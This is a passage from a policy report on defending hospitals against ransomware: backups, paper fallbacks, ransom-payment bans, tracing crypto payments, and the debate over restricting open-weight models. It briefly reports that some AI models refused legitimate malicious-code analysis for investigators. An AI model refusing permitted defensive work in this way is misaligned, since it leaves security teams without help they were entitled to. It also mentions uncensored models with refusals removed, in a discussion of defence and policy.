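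Strengthening logins costs less than most of these measures. Requiring a second proof of identity at login might have stopped the attacks on Change Healthcare and Colonial Pipeline.

#### Backups

Attackers know that backups reduce their bargaining power. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. Among victims whose data was encrypted, 67% of those with compromised backups paid a ransom, compared with 36% of those whose backups survived. Organisations with safe backups were probably better prepared in other ways too, so the backups may not explain the whole difference.

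An offline backup is physically disconnected from the network, so attackers on the network can't reach it. Staff have to practise restoring from it, since an untested copy may be incomplete or take weeks to load. Paying a ransom may not let a hospital reopen quickly, because recovery can be slow even with a decryption key. The gang that attacked Ireland's public health service in May 2021 handed over a key for free within a week, but the service needed until September to recover all its servers.

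Backups don't help with stolen data, which now gives gangs much of their power over victims. A clinic can reduce that danger only by keeping fewer records, limiting who can open them and watching for large transfers out of the network. These measures are less reliable than a backup, but they would matter more if an uncensored model could sort stolen files and write a specific threat for each patient.

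#### Working without computers

The Medicare study found that deaths rose most during the attacks that disrupted hospitals most. That is a good reason for hospitals to practise working without computers, although the study didn't test whether practice saves lives. Staff need printed medication lists, paper forms for ordering tests and a way to get results to the right ward. They also need to know when to send ambulances elsewhere, and neighbouring hospitals need to know the patients are coming.

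Rehearsals should include the loss of a supplier such as Synnovis. A hospital might arrange for another laboratory to take its most urgent samples, but spare capacity costs money every year and may never be needed.

Cost is the main objection to this advice. A hospital with a 2% profit margin can't replace its old equipment at once, and it also needs money for the staff to follow standard practice. Governments could pay for some of the equipment and staff directly, which would probably protect patients sooner than trying to control models that criminals already have.

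### How authorities can cut off the money

Ransomware gangs need victims to pay, whatever software they use, and this matters more to them than the price of a model. As a rough illustration, suppose an affiliate pays the average $439 for access to a network and $46 to run GLM-5.2, and that one attempt in 20 succeeds. The success rate is invented, but the other figures come from the market. If 28% of victims pay the 2025 median of $59,565, each attempt costs $485 and brings in about $834 on average, before the ransomware's developers take their share.

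A free model would save the affiliate at most $46 per attempt. Halving the share of victims who pay would cost the affiliate about $417 and make the average attempt unprofitable. The result would change if a better model also raised the success rate, and a few very large ransoms make the true average higher than the median. Even so, measures that discourage ransom payments could clearly offset a much larger saving than a free model provides.

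#### Limiting ransom payments

In July 2025, the British government said it would ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, including the NHS, councils and schools. Businesses not covered by the ban would have to tell the government before paying, so that officials could warn them if the money might go to a sanctioned group. North Carolina and Florida had already banned ransom payments by state and local agencies.

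A ban on ransom payments could deter attacks on hospitals if gangs believed that the hospitals could never pay, but there is little good evidence that bans work this way. Affiliates often buy access before they know much about the victim, and a gang may attack anyway to sell the data or frighten the next target. Gangs could also attack private suppliers that the ban doesn't cover.

The most serious objection to a ban on ransom payments is that it could harm patients at the first hospitals attacked under it. If patients were in danger and paying seemed the fastest way to restore care, the ban would put them at risk for the sake of future patients. The hospital might also pay secretly, leaving the police with less information than they get now. A ban is easier to defend if the government also promises emergency staff and money to any hospital that is attacked. Requiring victims to report payments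 is less risky and would improve the poor statistics on ransomware, but it would deter fewer attackers.

#### Tracing payments and pressing exchanges

Investigators can trace a ransom payment through Bitcoin's public record, and criminals usually need an exchange or a broker to turn it into ordinary money. A language model cannot erase a transaction or make an honest exchange accept suspicious funds.

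Authorities can require cryptocurrency exchanges to identify customers, freeze stolen money and report suspicious transfers, and can punish those that don't. The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, an exchange popular with Russian criminals, in April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three years. Police seized its websites in March 2025, and its customers moved to a successor called Grinex, which the Treasury sanctioned that August.

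Exchanges can reappear under new names, as uncensored models can, but rebuilding an exchange's customers, reserves and trading partners takes longer than re-uploading a deleted model. Total ransom payments fell after police action against two large gangs in 2023 and 2024, so disruption can help even when it's temporary. It works less well against criminals who use brokers in countries that don't cooperate, and tighter rules also reduce honest customers' privacy somewhat.

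### Should governments restrict open models?

People who want restrictions argue that easy access brings in attackers who would otherwise lack the skill or patience. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that near-frontier capability was now available to anyone "with no guardrails" (Stokel-Walker). Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but add that defenders can benefit from the same capabilities.

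Z.ai made the opposite case when it announced GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software need strong tools as much as large companies do. Hugging Face's experience supports this, because its investigators turned to GLM-5.2 after American models refused to analyse malicious code. Open weights also let a hospital process patient records without sending them to another company. Much of the research on safer models, including the work on data filtering, depends on models whose weights independent researchers can examine.

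Even some experts on uncensored models are undecided. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped explain how refusal works inside a model, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

Open models may help attackers sooner than defenders. A security team that finds a flaw still has to get thousands of organisations to install the fix, and an attacker can exploit any that haven't. Defenders do have some advantages, since they can inspect their own systems and work openly with software makers. Large technology companies are therefore likely to gain from open models sooner than a small hospital with two IT staff, even though the hospital needs more protection.

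Restrictions could still be worthwhile if they focused on future models. Existing copies will remain, and people may find better ways to use them, but the models won't gain new capabilities by themselves. Restrictions are probably too late to make much difference to extortion letters, because small models that anyone can already download write them well enough. They would be more useful against agents that can attack a well-defended network alone, since open models can't yet do that reliably.

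A ban on possessing capable open models would bind hospitals, universities and security companies, while criminals who already break more serious laws could keep using their copies. Rules for the few developers that can afford to train such models would burden defenders less. Governments could require these developers to test a version of each model with its refusals removed, give defenders early access, and withhold the weights if the model crossed an agreed level of capability. China, the United States and the European Union would all need to agree to these rules, because a single developer that released comparable weights could make everyone else's restraint largely pointless.
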